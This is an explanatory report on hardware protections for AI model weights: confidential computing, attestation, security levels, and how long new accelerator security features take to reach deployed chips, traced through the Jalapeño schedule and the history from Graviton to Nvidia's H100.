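# Hardware lead times for confidential computing and tamper-resistant AI accelerators

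## What a chip must do to keep model weights secret

Confidential computing protects data while a processor is working on it. Cloud customers first used it on general-purpose processors (CPUs) to keep their records secret from the company renting them the machine. In 2023 the chipmaker Nvidia extended it to accelerators, the chips that do the heavy arithmetic of AI. AI developers want it to protect their models, which often run on other companies' servers. Some also want tamper resistance, which is harder to achieve. A tamper-resistant device keeps its secrets even from a person who holds it and can open it up. Both protections depend on circuits that engineers must design into the chip before it is manufactured, so a developer who decides today to require them has to wait. The length of that wait, called the lead time, depends on what the chip has to do.

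Developers want to protect a model's weights, a large file of numerical parameters learned in training. The weights hold nearly everything that the spending on training produced. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the American research organisation RAND (2024), compares the costs of training and running a model. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running such a model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (a token is about three quarters of a word). A thief who has the weights needs only the architecture and the money to run the model, and the structure of the weights may reveal the architecture.

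A thief who obtains a single copy of a model's weights can duplicate it, retrain it to remove its safeguards and serve it to others, and the owner cannot recall it. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly; the press reports it cited concern models from Meta and Mistral. The size of the weights helps the defender, because copying terabytes of data is easier to notice. Weights also form a single digital object that an organisation can secure, unlike research know-how, which *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) found scattered across code, documents and people's heads.

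### From storage to the compute cores

Ordinary encryption protects data well at rest (in storage) and in transit (on a network). Data in use (in a processor) is harder to protect. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) explains that a model's arithmetic needs the actual values of the weights. Homomorphic encryption, which computes on data without decrypting it, is not yet fast enough for large models. Every server that runs a model therefore holds readable weights somewhere, and the chip designer has to make that place small and hard to reach.

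The weights start in storage, encrypted if the developer has taken basic care. When the service starts, the server copies them into host memory, the CPU's ordinary memory. From there they cross PCIe, the standard connection between a CPU and its add-on devices, into the accelerator's high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits beside the compute die in the same package. They stay in HBM for as long as the service runs, according to *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026), and the compute cores read them on every pass through the model without changing them.

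On an unprotected server, the weights are readable at every point after decryption. The operating system can read host memory, and so can the hypervisor, the software that divides one machine into several virtual ones. Jain and colleagues cite two earlier attacks on weights that have left host memory. Hermes reconstructed a neural network without loss by recording only PCIe traffic, and TunnelS used modified drivers to copy the contents of HBM while the model kept running. Neither attack needed the serving software's map of memory, because AI frameworks store weights in long contiguous blocks and read them in a fixed order, so an attacker can work out where each layer begins from the raw bytes.

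The remedy is a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor whose contents the rest of the machine cannot read or alter. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), an industry group's reference text, requires a TEE to provide assurance that outsiders cannot view or change its data or change its code. A virtual machine that runs entirely inside a TEE is called a confidential virtual machine. The CPU encrypts its memory with keys that the hypervisor never holds.

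A protection's trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that must behave correctly for the protection to hold. A TEE removes the host operating system, the hypervisor and the cloud's administrators from that base, but the chip, its firmware, its manufacturer and the program running inside the TEE remain. The base rests on the root of trust, a small block of hardware and fixed code that holds the chip's identity keys and checks everything loaded after it.

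A TEE on the CPU alone leaves HBM exposed, so the boundary has to reach the accelerator. This is how the path looks with and without that extension:

| Where the weights are | Ordinary server | TEE on both CPU and accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | Ciphertext, if the developer encrypts | Ciphertext |
| Host memory | Readable by host software and administrators | Ciphertext to the host; readable inside the confidential virtual machine |
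| PCIe link | Readable | Ciphertext |
| Accelerator memory (HBM) | Readable | Closed to outside software; plaintext in the memory cells on Nvidia's H100 |
| Compute cores | Readable | Plaintext, with debugging features off |

With two TEEs, the arrangement Nvidia's H100 uses, the confidential virtual machine decrypts the weights and re-encrypts them for the link to the accelerator, which decrypts them again. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also describe a design in which only the accelerator ever obtains the key. The host forwards ciphertext it cannot decrypt, so the CPU is no longer part of the trusted computing base for the weights.

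Sources disagree about whether Nvidia's newer chips encrypt their HBM. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) says the B100, from the Blackwell generation that followed the H100, adds HBM encryption, but the claim was hard to examine because no cloud yet offered the chip with confidential computing switched on. Jain and colleagues, writing nine months later, describe the memory of both generations as access-controlled plaintext and argue that encrypting it would slow every read too much. Until this is settled, a cautious developer would plan for plaintext. Jain and colleagues also say that most inference (running a trained model) still happens without any of these protections, which they attribute to added latency of roughly 10 to 20 percent.

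### One attestation, in order

A TEE is of little use to a developer who cannot check remotely that a machine has one. Attestation provides the evidence. Suppose a developer encrypts its weights with a key K, puts the ciphertext in cloud storage, and keeps K on a key server. A rented machine then starts up.

1. As the machine boots, its hardware computes a hash of the software it loads. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the input changes. The resulting value, m = H(software), is the measurement.
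2. The program inside the TEE generates a fresh pair of keys and keeps the private one to itself. The hardware then signs a document containing m and the public key, using an identity key that only the genuine chip should hold.
3. A verifier, which may be the key server itself, checks that the signature traces back to the manufacturer and that m matches a version of the software that the developer has approved.
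4. If both checks pass, the key server encrypts K with the public key from the document and sends it back. The host relays the message but cannot open it.
5. The program in the TEE recovers K with its private key and decrypts the weights inside the boundary.

Real systems encrypt the weights with one key and encrypt that key with a second, which never leaves the key server. When the TEE spans two chips, the verifier needs evidence from both. For Nvidia's Blackwell systems, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a signed statement from the Intel CPU and a separate report from the GPU.

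The procedure has weaknesses that no chip can fix. A measurement identifies software but does not show that it is secure, so a flawed program will pass if the developer has approved it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore want the source code to be open to audit, and a build process that lets anyone compile the same source and get the same binary. They also warn that if the key server still accepts an old program with a known vulnerability, an attacker can load that program. A key server inside the developer's own cloud account is only as safe as the account, since an intruder with administrator rights could edit the access policy and decrypt the weights without attacking the TEE.

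Attestation also doesn't identify who is operating the machine, which is the central criticism in *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025). A genuine chip can produce equally valid signatures in a guarded data center and on an attacker's workbench.

### Keeping out the host, keeping out the person holding the device

Confidential computing aims to keep out the host's software and administrators, while tamper resistance aims to stop someone who has the device in hand, by blocking or detecting intrusion and erasing the keys. People often confuse the two, partly because of the standard definitions. The Confidential Computing Consortium lists "anyone else with physical access to the hardware" among the parties a TEE might exclude, but the protection described in its threat model is much more limited.

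That threat model covers what the consortium calls basic physical attacks: pulling data out of chilled memory modules, monitoring a bus, or plugging a malicious device into an existing port. It excludes long or invasive attacks on the chip, such as scraping away its layers or probing it with an electron microscope, and sabotage during manufacture. The consortium concedes that coverage varies by chip and vendor. *Narrowing the Gap* describes a narrower threat model for confidential virtual machines, one that excludes physical protection and side channels altogether. The customer then relies on the cloud company's guards and locks. A side channel is a leak through, for example, power draw or timing. If a chip uses more power to process a 1 than a 0, someone measuring that power can work out a secret key.

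Confidential computing is designed to exclude hostile administrators, but ANSSI (2025), the French cybersecurity agency, does not consider it secure enough against one who mounts targeted, active attacks. The agency does regard it as a worthwhile extra layer that shrinks the trusted computing base. The consortium aims to make attacks not "economically or logically viable", and it allows that nation states may weigh the economics differently. Model weights that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to produce make attacks more worthwhile for other attackers too.

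### Attackers and security levels

Developers and policy researchers usually describe how much protection they want using RAND's security levels. RAND sorted attacks into five classes of operational capacity (OC1 to OC5) and defined a security level (SL1 to SL5) to withstand each class. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Rough scale of one operation |
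|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | OC2: professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with far less money but real access |
| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources |
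| SL5 | OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND describes the higher security levels more cautiously. An SL1 system "can likely thwart" amateurs, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority state operations. RAND's experts also disagreed most about the upper levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, and others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

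Confidential computing first appears on the list at SL4, on the conditions that the TEE includes protections against physical attack, the key to the weights originates in the TEE and stays there, and only audited, signed code runs inside. According to elsiejang1's *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, RAND noted in 2024 that GPU implementations did not meet the condition on physical attack. An accelerator therefore does not satisfy SL4 just by offering confidential computing. The classes also rank attackers mainly by resources, which do not determine physical access. For example, a disgruntled data-center technician belongs in OC3 but may already have physical access to the server.

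In 2024, RAND considered SL5 unattainable. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) argues that purpose-built SL5 facilities are now possible with proven technology, for users who can accept limited connectivity and fixed software. Most commercial AI services could not operate under those limits.

### The four parts of lead time

Lead time runs from the decision to require a protection to the day it is usable on the machines that hold the weights. Its four parts are design, cloud support, fleet replacement and repair. Some of these can overlap, so their sum is closer to an upper bound than a forecast.

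Design runs from a written requirement to working silicon. The important date is tape-out, when the chipmaker sends the finished design for manufacture. After that, changing the logic means making a new version of the chip. Firmware updates can make some later corrections, but the Confidential Computing Consortium notes that replacing a cryptographic algorithm built into hardware is generally impractical.

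Once chips with the feature exist, the cloud company has to make its hypervisor, drivers and attestation services work with the new mode. It then has to bring the service to general availability, when ordinary customers can buy it with support. A developer that rents its machines doesn't benefit from the feature until then.

Replacing a whole fleet takes longer than getting the first protected machine. Jain and colleagues point out that when a model is spread across many nodes or accelerators, a single one outside the TEE breaks the protection. Large developers also use chips from several suppliers. According to elsiejang1, Anthropic runs its models on Nvidia GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium, so its weights are only as safe as the least secure chip that holds them. Anthropic could keep its most sensitive weights only on protected machines, but would then have fewer machines to run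 them on.

If a chip's firmware has a flaw, the manufacturer can issue an update, and key servers can withhold keys from any machine whose measurement shows the old version. This works only while some component beneath the updated firmware remains trustworthy. A flaw in the root of trust leaves no such component, so the fix may be a new chip, which would require another round of design, cloud support and fleet replacement.

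## How long a new security feature takes to reach working chips

In June 2026 OpenAI and the chip company Broadcom unveiled Jalapeño, an accelerator for running trained models. OpenAI and the reporters and analysts it briefed have since disclosed enough dates to time most stages of the project, which is rare for an AI chip. The project was unusually quick, so its timeline works best as a lower bound on how long a chip with a new security feature would take.

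### From requirement to volume production

A chip project starts with product definition. Viswanathan (2019), in *Silicon*, says this stage sets the chip's features, manufacturing process, power and performance targets, and area, which determines much of its cost. Architects then test these choices on a simulated high-level model. A security requirement is easiest to add at this stage, because the architects can still weigh it against other features. A memory encryption engine, for example, takes up area, draws power and delays memory reads. OpenAI spent about five months or less on this stage for its Jalapeño chip. Infobae's *OpenAI revela cómo diseñó el chip Jalapeño* (2026) puts the time from first architecture to first chip at under 20 months, and the later stages account for about 15 of those.

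In the next stage, logic design, engineers describe the chip's behaviour in code at the register-transfer level (RTL), which specifies what data moves where on each tick of the clock. They verify the code by simulating it and looking for errors in the chip's behaviour. Verification takes roughly half of project time, according to Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study*, a survey of 604 people who work on chip projects. At the RTL freeze, the team stops changing the logic. Physical designers then finish placing and wiring the circuits, check timing and electrical interference, and send the design to the factory, a step called tape-out.

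OpenAI's custom AI chip, Jalapeño, went from first RTL to tape-out in about nine months, according to ServeTheHome's conference report *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). In Tom's Hardware's *‘This is how AI should be used’*, OpenAI's head of hardware, Richard Ho, says this typically took 18 months to two years in the past, often with existing designs to build on.

A new security requirement can enter a chip's design only until the RTL freeze. ServeTheHome reports that OpenAI accepted major changes until the day of the freeze. But a security block added that late would still need verification and could disturb circuits the team had already checked. A developer that buys its chips from another company would have to get the requirement into a contract well before tape-out.

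Fabrication took about six months. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, date the tape-out to November 2025, and the first chips came back in May 2026. That seems normal, since Silicon Forward's *Semiconductor Chip Manufacturing* gives 24 to 28 weeks for chips in general, including 16 to 18 weeks to make the wafers.

Engineers then power up and test the first chips, a stage they call bring-up. They usually find enough faults to need a second version. The first version, labelled A0, rarely goes into production, according to SemiAnalysis' *The EDA Primer*. Every new version needs new masks, the stencils used to print the circuit, which cost tens of millions of dollars for an advanced chip and add months to the schedule. In Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study*, which draws on the same survey, only 5 percent of respondents on custom chip projects reported success with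 their first silicon, down from 14.4 percent in 2024. Shan and colleagues report that OpenAI already had a second version of Jalapeño in the factory after about three months of bring-up.

During qualification, the company checks that the chip and its servers run reliably in service. OpenAI was still qualifying Jalapeño in August 2026, when it published *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference*. It planned to begin deployment by the end of the year, about seven months after first silicon. Volume production takes longer, and Shan and colleagues expect output to rise gradually over 2027, with most of it near the end of the year.

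### What can change after tape-out

Chipmakers can change a finished chip's firmware, patch its microcode (the low-level instructions a processor uses to carry out complex operations) and set its fuses. A fuse is a tiny link that the manufacturer burns once, for example to store a key, disable a debugging port or block old firmware. These changes only control circuits the chip already has. A chipmaker that expects customers to want a protection in the future can build in the circuit but leave it off, then enable it with a firmware update.

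A firmware update can't add a security feature that depends on circuits the chip lacks. Memory encryption has to sit in line with the memory controller to keep the loss of speed small, according to a 2020 article on server security in The Next Platform. Isolation logic checks each memory access against a record of who owns that memory, so it needs circuits on the same path. Secret keys need storage that the rest of the chip cannot read. AMD's first Epyc server chips kept theirs in a separate security processor with its own read-only and working memory.

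Software can sometimes stand in for missing hardware. In *Honeycomb*, Mai, Zhao and colleagues (2023) objected that many proposed TEEs for GPUs need hardware changes with "a long lead time", and built a software version on an ordinary AMD graphics card. Before each GPU program runs, their validator checks that its instructions can reach only the memory allotted to it. If the validator cannot confirm this in advance, the program gets extra checks as it runs. Language models such as BERT ran about 2 percent slower.

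Honeycomb still depends on other hardware, including a TEE in the CPU and a trusted connection between the CPU and the GPU. It leaves data in GPU memory unencrypted, and it assumes that the customer knows what hardware the server contains and which slot holds the GPU. A developer could adopt this kind of protection much sooner than a new chip, but would have to trust the GPU's identity without verifying it.

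### A schedule from January 2027

Suppose a developer or chipmaker decides in January 2027 that a future accelerator must encrypt its HBM. The table gives a short case and a long one because AnySilicon, a trade site, recommends planning such a project with a range for each phase rather than a single date.

The short case uses the same intervals as Jalapeño. In the long case, the requirement comes just too late for one generation's architecture stage and goes into the next generation, whose architecture closes a year later. Logic design then takes the full two years of Ho's older norm, and a second version adds a six-month fabrication run. The year's delay and the length of the second run are assumptions.

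| Stage | Short case | Reached | Long case | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture, including any wait | 5 months | June 2027 | 12 months | January 2028 |
| Logic design to tape-out | 9 months | March 2028 | 24 months | January 2030 |
| Fabrication of first silicon | 6 months | September 2028 | 6 months | July 2030 |
| Second version | No added time | September 2028 | 6 months | January 2031 |
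| Bring-up and qualification, to first use | 7 months | April 2029 | 7 months | August 2031 |
| Total | 27 months | April 2029 | 55 months | August 2031 |

The two cases differ by 28 months, and logic design accounts for 15 of them. The short case also assumes that OpenAI deploys Jalapeño by the end of 2026, as planned, and that work on a second version overlaps with testing of the first. Both cases end when the chip's owner first uses it in a data center, so neither includes the wait for cloud support.

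Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), an early TEE for CPUs, suggests that the long case is realistic. Intel offered SGX in its entry-level Xeon server chips from 2015. It planned to bring the feature to mainstream server processors with its Ice Lake generation, which The Next Platform expected to start shipping in late 2020 and to launch formally in early 2021. That is a wait of at least five years for a feature Intel was already selling. Some of the delay was unrelated to security, because repeated delays to Intel's new manufacturing process also delayed Ice Lake.

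### Why yearly launches do not mean a one-year wait

Nvidia aims to launch a new generation of AI accelerators about once a year. Because each generation takes longer than a year to develop, a chipmaker can only keep that schedule by working on several at once. If each takes three years, three are in progress at any time. It may therefore be too late to add a feature missing from this year's chip to next year's. OpenAI also works on several generations at once. In August 2026, with Jalapeño still in qualification, its second generation was approaching tape-out and its third was in development, according to Tom's Hardware.

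Shan and colleagues report that Nvidia finalized the design of its Rubin accelerator for manufacturing (tape-out) in October 2025, and that systems built on it were starting to ship in late August 2026, about ten months later. The next table uses that ten-month gap to work back to when a hypothetical chipmaker that ships a new accelerator every January must begin logic design.

| Chip ships | Tape-out | Logic design begins, if it takes 18 to 24 months | Logic design begins, if it takes 9 months |
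|---|---|---|---|
| January 2028 | March 2027 | March to September 2025 | June 2026 |
| January 2029 | March 2028 | March to September 2026 | June 2027 |
| January 2030 | March 2029 | March to September 2027 | June 2028 |

At the older pace, a requirement that a customer states in January 2027 comes after logic design has begun on the 2028 and 2029 chips. It could still get into the 2029 chip before the RTL freeze if the change were small or the customer important enough. Otherwise it would go into the 2030 chip, three years after the request. If logic design took nine months, the architecture of the 2029 chip could still be changed, and the customer would get the feature a year sooner.

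### Whether AI-assisted design changes the estimate

Jalapeño is the best evidence that lead times could fall. OpenAI (2026) announced that it had gone from initial design to tape-out in nine months, which it believes is the fastest development cycle for any chip of this class, and gave part of the credit to its own AI models. The nine months run from first RTL to tape-out, although one line of the announcement describes them as running from design to production. Shan and colleagues count about 16 months from the first hiring to tape-out, and production at scale had not yet begun in August 2026.

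The AI models helped most with writing the logic. OpenAI's engineers used XLS, a tool that turns something close to ordinary program code into a hardware description, and one of them, Chris Leary, said the models did best with what looked like software. The models helped much less with physical design, which still depended heavily on Broadcom and human engineers, according to Xataka's *Diseñar un chip de IA suele llevar años* (2026). OpenAI used standard industry tools for the final checks before tape-out and saved time by avoiding difficult techniques such as 3D chip stacking. Ho would not promise nine months for later chips, though he expects them to go faster than they would without AI.

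Some engineers expect much larger savings. Chen (2026), in *Semiconductor Development Cycles Will Shrink Faster Than Expected*, argues that development could fall to a third of its present length because teams now fix design problems in days instead of weeks. A third of Ho's older norm would be six to eight months, slightly less than Jalapeño took. That would cut only one to three months from the short case above. Even if logic design and verification took no time, the short case would still need 18 months for architecture, fabrication and qualification.

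A security feature might also gain less from AI than Jalapeño did. OpenAI mentions no confidential computing or other security feature in its June announcement or its August results, so the project shows little about how long one would take. AI did well on tasks that had a score to improve. Infobae reports that one attention routine, part of the software that runs a language model, went from 0.31 percent of the chip's theoretical limit to 88.94 percent in about 40 hours. Engineers have no comparable score for security. They have to show that no sequence of inputs, even one designed by an attacker, will expose a key or open another customer's memory, and a chip can run every normal workload correctly and still have such a flaw.

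Security features also depend on parts of a chip that different teams check separately. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* describes products that fail because of how their parts interact, even though each block is correct and the software has booted in emulation. An encrypted memory system can fail this way because it needs the encryption engine, key storage, firmware and driver to work together. Survey respondents listed security among the reasons for making a new version of a chip. Siemens sells verification tools and benefits if the problem looks serious, but it cautions that the survey cannot show why first-silicon success has fallen.

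AI could still shorten security verification by generating tests and searching for flaws, and OpenAI says it sped up verification of Jalapeño. Certification time would probably shrink the least, because an independent laboratory has to examine the finished product and so does much of its work after fabrication. A second version may need another examination. Neither case in the schedule includes certification, so a buyer that requires it before first use would have to wait longer.

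A developer that designed its own chip could put a security requirement into the architecture without persuading a supplier. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) reports that Anthropic confirmed in August that it was looking to set up an in-house design effort. However, companies new to chip design are more likely to need extra versions. Siemens' *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies*, based on the 2024 survey, reports that first-silicon success fell especially sharply among companies that once bought chips and now design their own.

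### Replacing the fleet

When the first protected accelerators are installed in a data center, many unprotected ones are already there. OpenAI and Broadcom plan to install 10 gigawatts of OpenAI-designed accelerators between the second half of 2026 and the end of 2029 (OpenAI, 2025). Even with a complete design and a committed buyer, the rollout is planned to take about three years.

Older machines stay in use during that time. Large cloud companies depreciate their servers over about five to six years, which is a rough guide to how long they expect to run them. Suppose a developer keeps accelerators for five years and buys only protected ones from April 2029, the end of the short case. If its fleet stays the same size and it replaces a fifth each year, 40 percent of its machines will be protected after two years. If the fleet doubles every year, the share after two years will be at least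 75 percent, because the fleet will have quadrupled. With or without growth, the last unprotected accelerator would leave service in April 2034, or in August 2036 if the first protected chips arrive at the end of the long case.

Companies are also reluctant to replace working machines for a small improvement. Ho told Tom's Hardware that he would not tape out a chip that was only 2 percent better, because the gain would not justify changing a fleet. A security feature that adds no speed, or slows the chip, gives a company even less commercial reason to retire accelerators early. It will usually arrive in a generation that customers want for its performance.

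While older, unprotected machines remain in use, a developer can keep its most valuable weights on protected ones only if protected chips exist for every job those weights require. Jalapeño is not designed for training, and OpenAI intends to keep deploying accelerators from Nvidia and other suppliers for both training and inference. If a developer added memory encryption only to an inference chip like Jalapeño, its newest weights would still spend months on unprotected training accelerators before reaching the protected chips.

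## From research prototypes to the H100

In 2018 a cloud customer could protect a program on the CPU with a TEE such as Intel's SGX, but that protection didn't cover work the program sent to a GPU, because no GPU had a TEE. Researchers at Microsoft and the University of Lisbon published a detailed design for one in October 2018, and Nvidia expected its first GPU with full confidential computing, the H100, to ship in October 2022. This four-year interval is the best-documented case of an accelerator security feature going from paper to product, although it is slightly different from a lead time.

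The main weakness in 2018 was the driver, the host software that controls the GPU. The driver allocated the GPU's memory among programs and wrote the page tables, which translate the addresses a program uses into physical locations. An attacker who had taken over the host could use the driver to add a victim's memory to another program's page table, then read it from that program, even if the victim's software ran in a CPU TEE.

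### Graviton

*Graviton* (Volos, Vaswani and Bruno, 2018) modifies the GPU's PCIe controller and its command processor, which takes instructions from the host and passes them to the GPU's computing and copying engines. It leaves the cores, the memory controller and the address-translation hardware unchanged. The design does not copy SGX because encrypting the GPU's memory and checking it for tampering would have used up capacity and bandwidth, and SGX-style checks on every address translation would have held up the cores.

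Under Graviton, the driver still controls where data goes, but it must send page-table changes to the command processor instead of writing them itself. The command processor records who owns each 4-kilobyte page of protected memory and rejects any request that would map one customer's page for another. This record takes 64 bits per page, or about 12 megabytes on a GPU with 6 gigabytes of memory, and is stored in a hidden region that neither the host nor the GPU's other engines can access. Sensitive code and data go in a protected region that the GPU's engines can access but the host can't. The rest of the memory stays open to the host for routine messages.

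A customer's work runs in a secure context, a set of GPU resources tied to the customer's cryptographic key. It works like this:

1. The manufacturer burns a secret key into the GPU's fuses. At each boot the GPU generates a new attestation key and signs it with the burned-in one.
2. The customer's software, inside a CPU TEE, asks for a secure context and supplies a public key.
3. The command processor generates a session key and encrypts it with that public key. It returns the result in a signed statement that includes the firmware version and whether debugging is on.
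4. The customer's software checks the statement and recovers the session key. It encrypts every later command with this key, and a counter exposes any command that the host drops, repeats or reorders.
5. To load data, the software encrypts it in the CPU TEE and has the ciphertext copied to the GPU, where a small program running on the cores decrypts it.
6. The driver needs the customer's authorization to take back individual pages from a secure context. It can destroy the whole context without permission, which stops the customer's work but leaks nothing, because the GPU wipes the pages before another context can use them.

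Volos and colleagues assumed an attacker who controls all the host's software and can tap the PCIe link. They trusted everything inside the GPU package, including the stacked memory, because they considered the package's internal connections extremely hard to tap. They did not consider side-channel attacks.

The Graviton prototype emulated the design on two ordinary Nvidia graphics cards, the GTX 780 and the GTX Titan Black, because no chip was available to run it. It replaced each new command with a series of existing commands that interrupted the host, where software carried out the checks intended for the command processor. The prototype provided no protection, because the design treats the host as untrusted and the customer's software did not run inside SGX, but it could be used to estimate roughly how fast Graviton would be.

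The reported overhead ranged from 17 percent for a small image classifier to 33 percent for a network trained on handwritten digits, with an option-pricing program at 26 percent. The 17 percent figure assumes a hardware engine for decrypting commands, which did not exist. In the emulator as built, the same classifier ran 53 percent slower in training and 73 percent slower during startup. Much of that slowdown came from decrypting each command in software, which took about 3 microseconds. The team estimated that a hardware engine would take about 30 nanoseconds.

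### Protection outside the GPU

*Heterogeneous Isolated Execution for Commodity GPUs* (Jang, Tang and colleagues, 2019) presents HIX, a design that changes the CPU and leaves the GPU as it is. HIX moves the GPU driver out of the operating system and into an SGX enclave (a TEE for a single program). When software tries to reach the GPU, the CPU checks that the request comes from that enclave and that nobody has tampered with the address translation. HIX also has to secure PCIe routing, because hostile software could otherwise change the routing registers and redirect the driver's messages to another device.

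HIX slowed a set of standard GPU benchmarks by 26 percent on average, in a test that combined a real GPU with an emulated CPU. Unlike Graviton, it does not protect against someone tapping the PCIe link, because its threat model excludes physical attacks. The same approach could protect other kinds of accelerator without new accelerator silicon, but a CPU maker would have to build the new checks, so a developer would still have to wait for a new chip.

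*Telekine* (Hunt, Jia and colleagues, 2020) showed that even a working GPU TEE would leak information through timing. The attack assumed a hostile operating system that could not read any data but could see when each step of an image-recognition model finished on the GPU. Using only these timings, a second model classified encrypted images into two classes with 78 percent accuracy. With more classes, the accuracy fell but stayed above chance. The attack recovered information about a customer's images, not about the weights, although the timing of each layer might also help a thief work out a model's architecture.

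Telekine removes the signal by making all traffic look the same. The customer's application runs on the customer's own computer and sends the cloud GPU commands of a fixed size at a fixed rate, with dummy commands when there is no work. One schedule might launch 16 GPU programs every 3 milliseconds and move 4 megabytes in each direction every 6 milliseconds. Training three image models took 10 to 22 percent longer. When running a trained model, the slowdown depended on how many images the customer sent at once. In a test of one model between Austin and Dallas, a batch of 64 images took 481 milliseconds instead of 462, while a single image took 200 milliseconds instead of 20. The single-image delay would be hard to accept in a service that answers one user at a time.

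Telekine assumes a GPU TEE like Graviton's, which no manufacturer sold at the time. Volos and colleagues had emulated Graviton's commands because they regarded the command processor as fixed hardware. Hunt and colleagues argued that most of Graviton could be a firmware change, since modern GPUs run their firmware on a fully programmable control processor. If they were right, existing chips could have had much of the protection without waiting for a new design cycle.

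Other researchers tried to avoid hardware changes. In *Building GPU TEEs using CPU Secure Enclaves with GEVisor*, Wu, Tian and Kim objected that current systems could not adopt the earlier designs that needed modified CPUs or GPUs. They proposed building a GPU TEE from SGX enclaves already on the market. Honeycomb, the 2023 software design for AMD cards, was also meant to avoid hardware changes, since owners of those cards would gain nothing from a TEE in Nvidia's next chip.

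| Design | What has to change | Reported slowdown | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graviton (2018) | GPU command processor and PCIe controller | 17–33% | Side channels |
| HIX (2019) | CPU and driver | 26% on average | Physical attacks |
| Telekine (2020) | Application moves to the customer's computer; GPU needs a TEE | 10–22% in training | Physical side channels, such as power draw |
| Honeycomb (2023) | Software only, on servers that already have a CPU TEE | About 2% on language models | No proof of the GPU's identity; unencrypted GPU memory |

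The slowdowns were measured on different programs and against different baselines, so they can't be used to rank the designs. None of the three earlier tests used a large language model. Graviton's slowdown came mostly from encrypting traffic to and from the GPU, so a model that stays in GPU memory and does a lot of computing per request should slow down less.

### The A100 preview

Microsoft turned to Nvidia to build production hardware. It names Graviton as one of two papers that set out its vision of confidential GPUs. In a 2023 post, Microsoft said the two companies had collaborated "over the last three years", which puts the start at about 2020. That is one to two years after Graviton was published, and the reasons for the wait are undocumented.

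Nvidia already had some of the technology it needed for confidential computing, because its GPUs could lock off a region of memory to stop people copying films during playback. Any engine except a secured display engine would fail if it read from the region and then tried to write outside it. Nvidia's engineers realised that new firmware could make the A100, a data-center GPU from the Ampere generation, use a similar lock for computation. They called the result Ampere Protected Memory.

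In this mode the A100 sets aside part of its HBM and blocks the host and neighbouring GPUs from reading it. A security microcontroller on the GPU decrypts data arriving from the CPU and copies it into the protected region. It also signs attestation reports, which the driver checks before sending anything. This partly supports Hunt and colleagues, because firmware did add protection to an existing chip. But it kept only data confidential, not code, and did not guarantee the integrity of either, so a hostile host could still interfere with the computation.

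On 22 March 2022, Microsoft invited customers to sign up for a private preview of Azure virtual machines with up to four protected A100s (*Azure confidential computing with NVIDIA GPUs for trustworthy AI*, 2022). Microsoft said it had spent the past year bringing these GPUs into Azure, so even a feature that needed no new GPU took about a year of joint work to reach a limited preview.

### The H100 and the interval

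Nvidia revealed the H100, from its Hopper generation, in the same month. *NVIDIA: H100 Hopper Accelerator Now in Full Production* (Smith, 2022) dates the unveiling to the company's conference in March, although an Nvidia press release that September gave April (Nvidia, 2022). The chip had been due in the third quarter of 2022, but on 20 September Nvidia said it was in full production and that the first systems would follow in October. There is no evidence that the security features caused the delay. October was only a planned date, so the first deliveries may have come a little later.

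| Event | Date | Months after Graviton |
|---|---|---|
| Volos and colleagues present Graviton | October 2018 | 0 |
| Jang and colleagues present HIX | April 2019 | 6 |
| Azure invites customers to the A100 preview; Nvidia reveals the H100 | March 2022 | 41 |
| First H100 systems due | October 2022 | 48 |
| Nvidia releases early-access software for the H100's confidential mode | July 2023 | 57 |

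The 48 months from prototype to chip fall between the 27-month and 55-month schedules worked out earlier for a new security feature. This is partly a coincidence, because those schedules start when a chipmaker decides to add the feature, while this interval starts when outside researchers published an idea. Nvidia made that decision much later. Its engineers asked for the confidential-computing features late in the H100's hardware development, and the hardware teams found a way to fit them in.

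The date of that request is not public, but Rubin's ten-month gap between tape-out and first shipments gives a rough latest date. If the H100 took as long, it taped out around December 2021, and the request must have come before then. The wait from request to silicon could have been well under four years. In that case, most of the interval would have been spent deciding to build the feature, which faster chip design cannot shorten.

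Nvidia could accept a late request partly because some of the parts, including the memory lock, already existed. According to Nvidia, the Turing and Ampere generations had also added encrypted firmware, a way to revoke old firmware, and defences against attackers who induce faults in the chip. Nvidia lists a root of trust on the die, with a boot process that measures the firmware, as new in Hopper. But Microsoft's account of the A100 already includes a hardware root of trust and measured boot, and neither company explains the difference. A chipmaker without such parts would probably have to leave a late request for the next generation.

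The first H100 buyers could not yet use the confidential mode. Nvidia still had to write new secure firmware and microcode, add support for the mode to the driver for CUDA (its programming platform), and set up a way for customers to verify attestations. It released the mode in early access about nine months after the first systems were due. Nvidia does not say which of these jobs took longest.

### Which ideas survived

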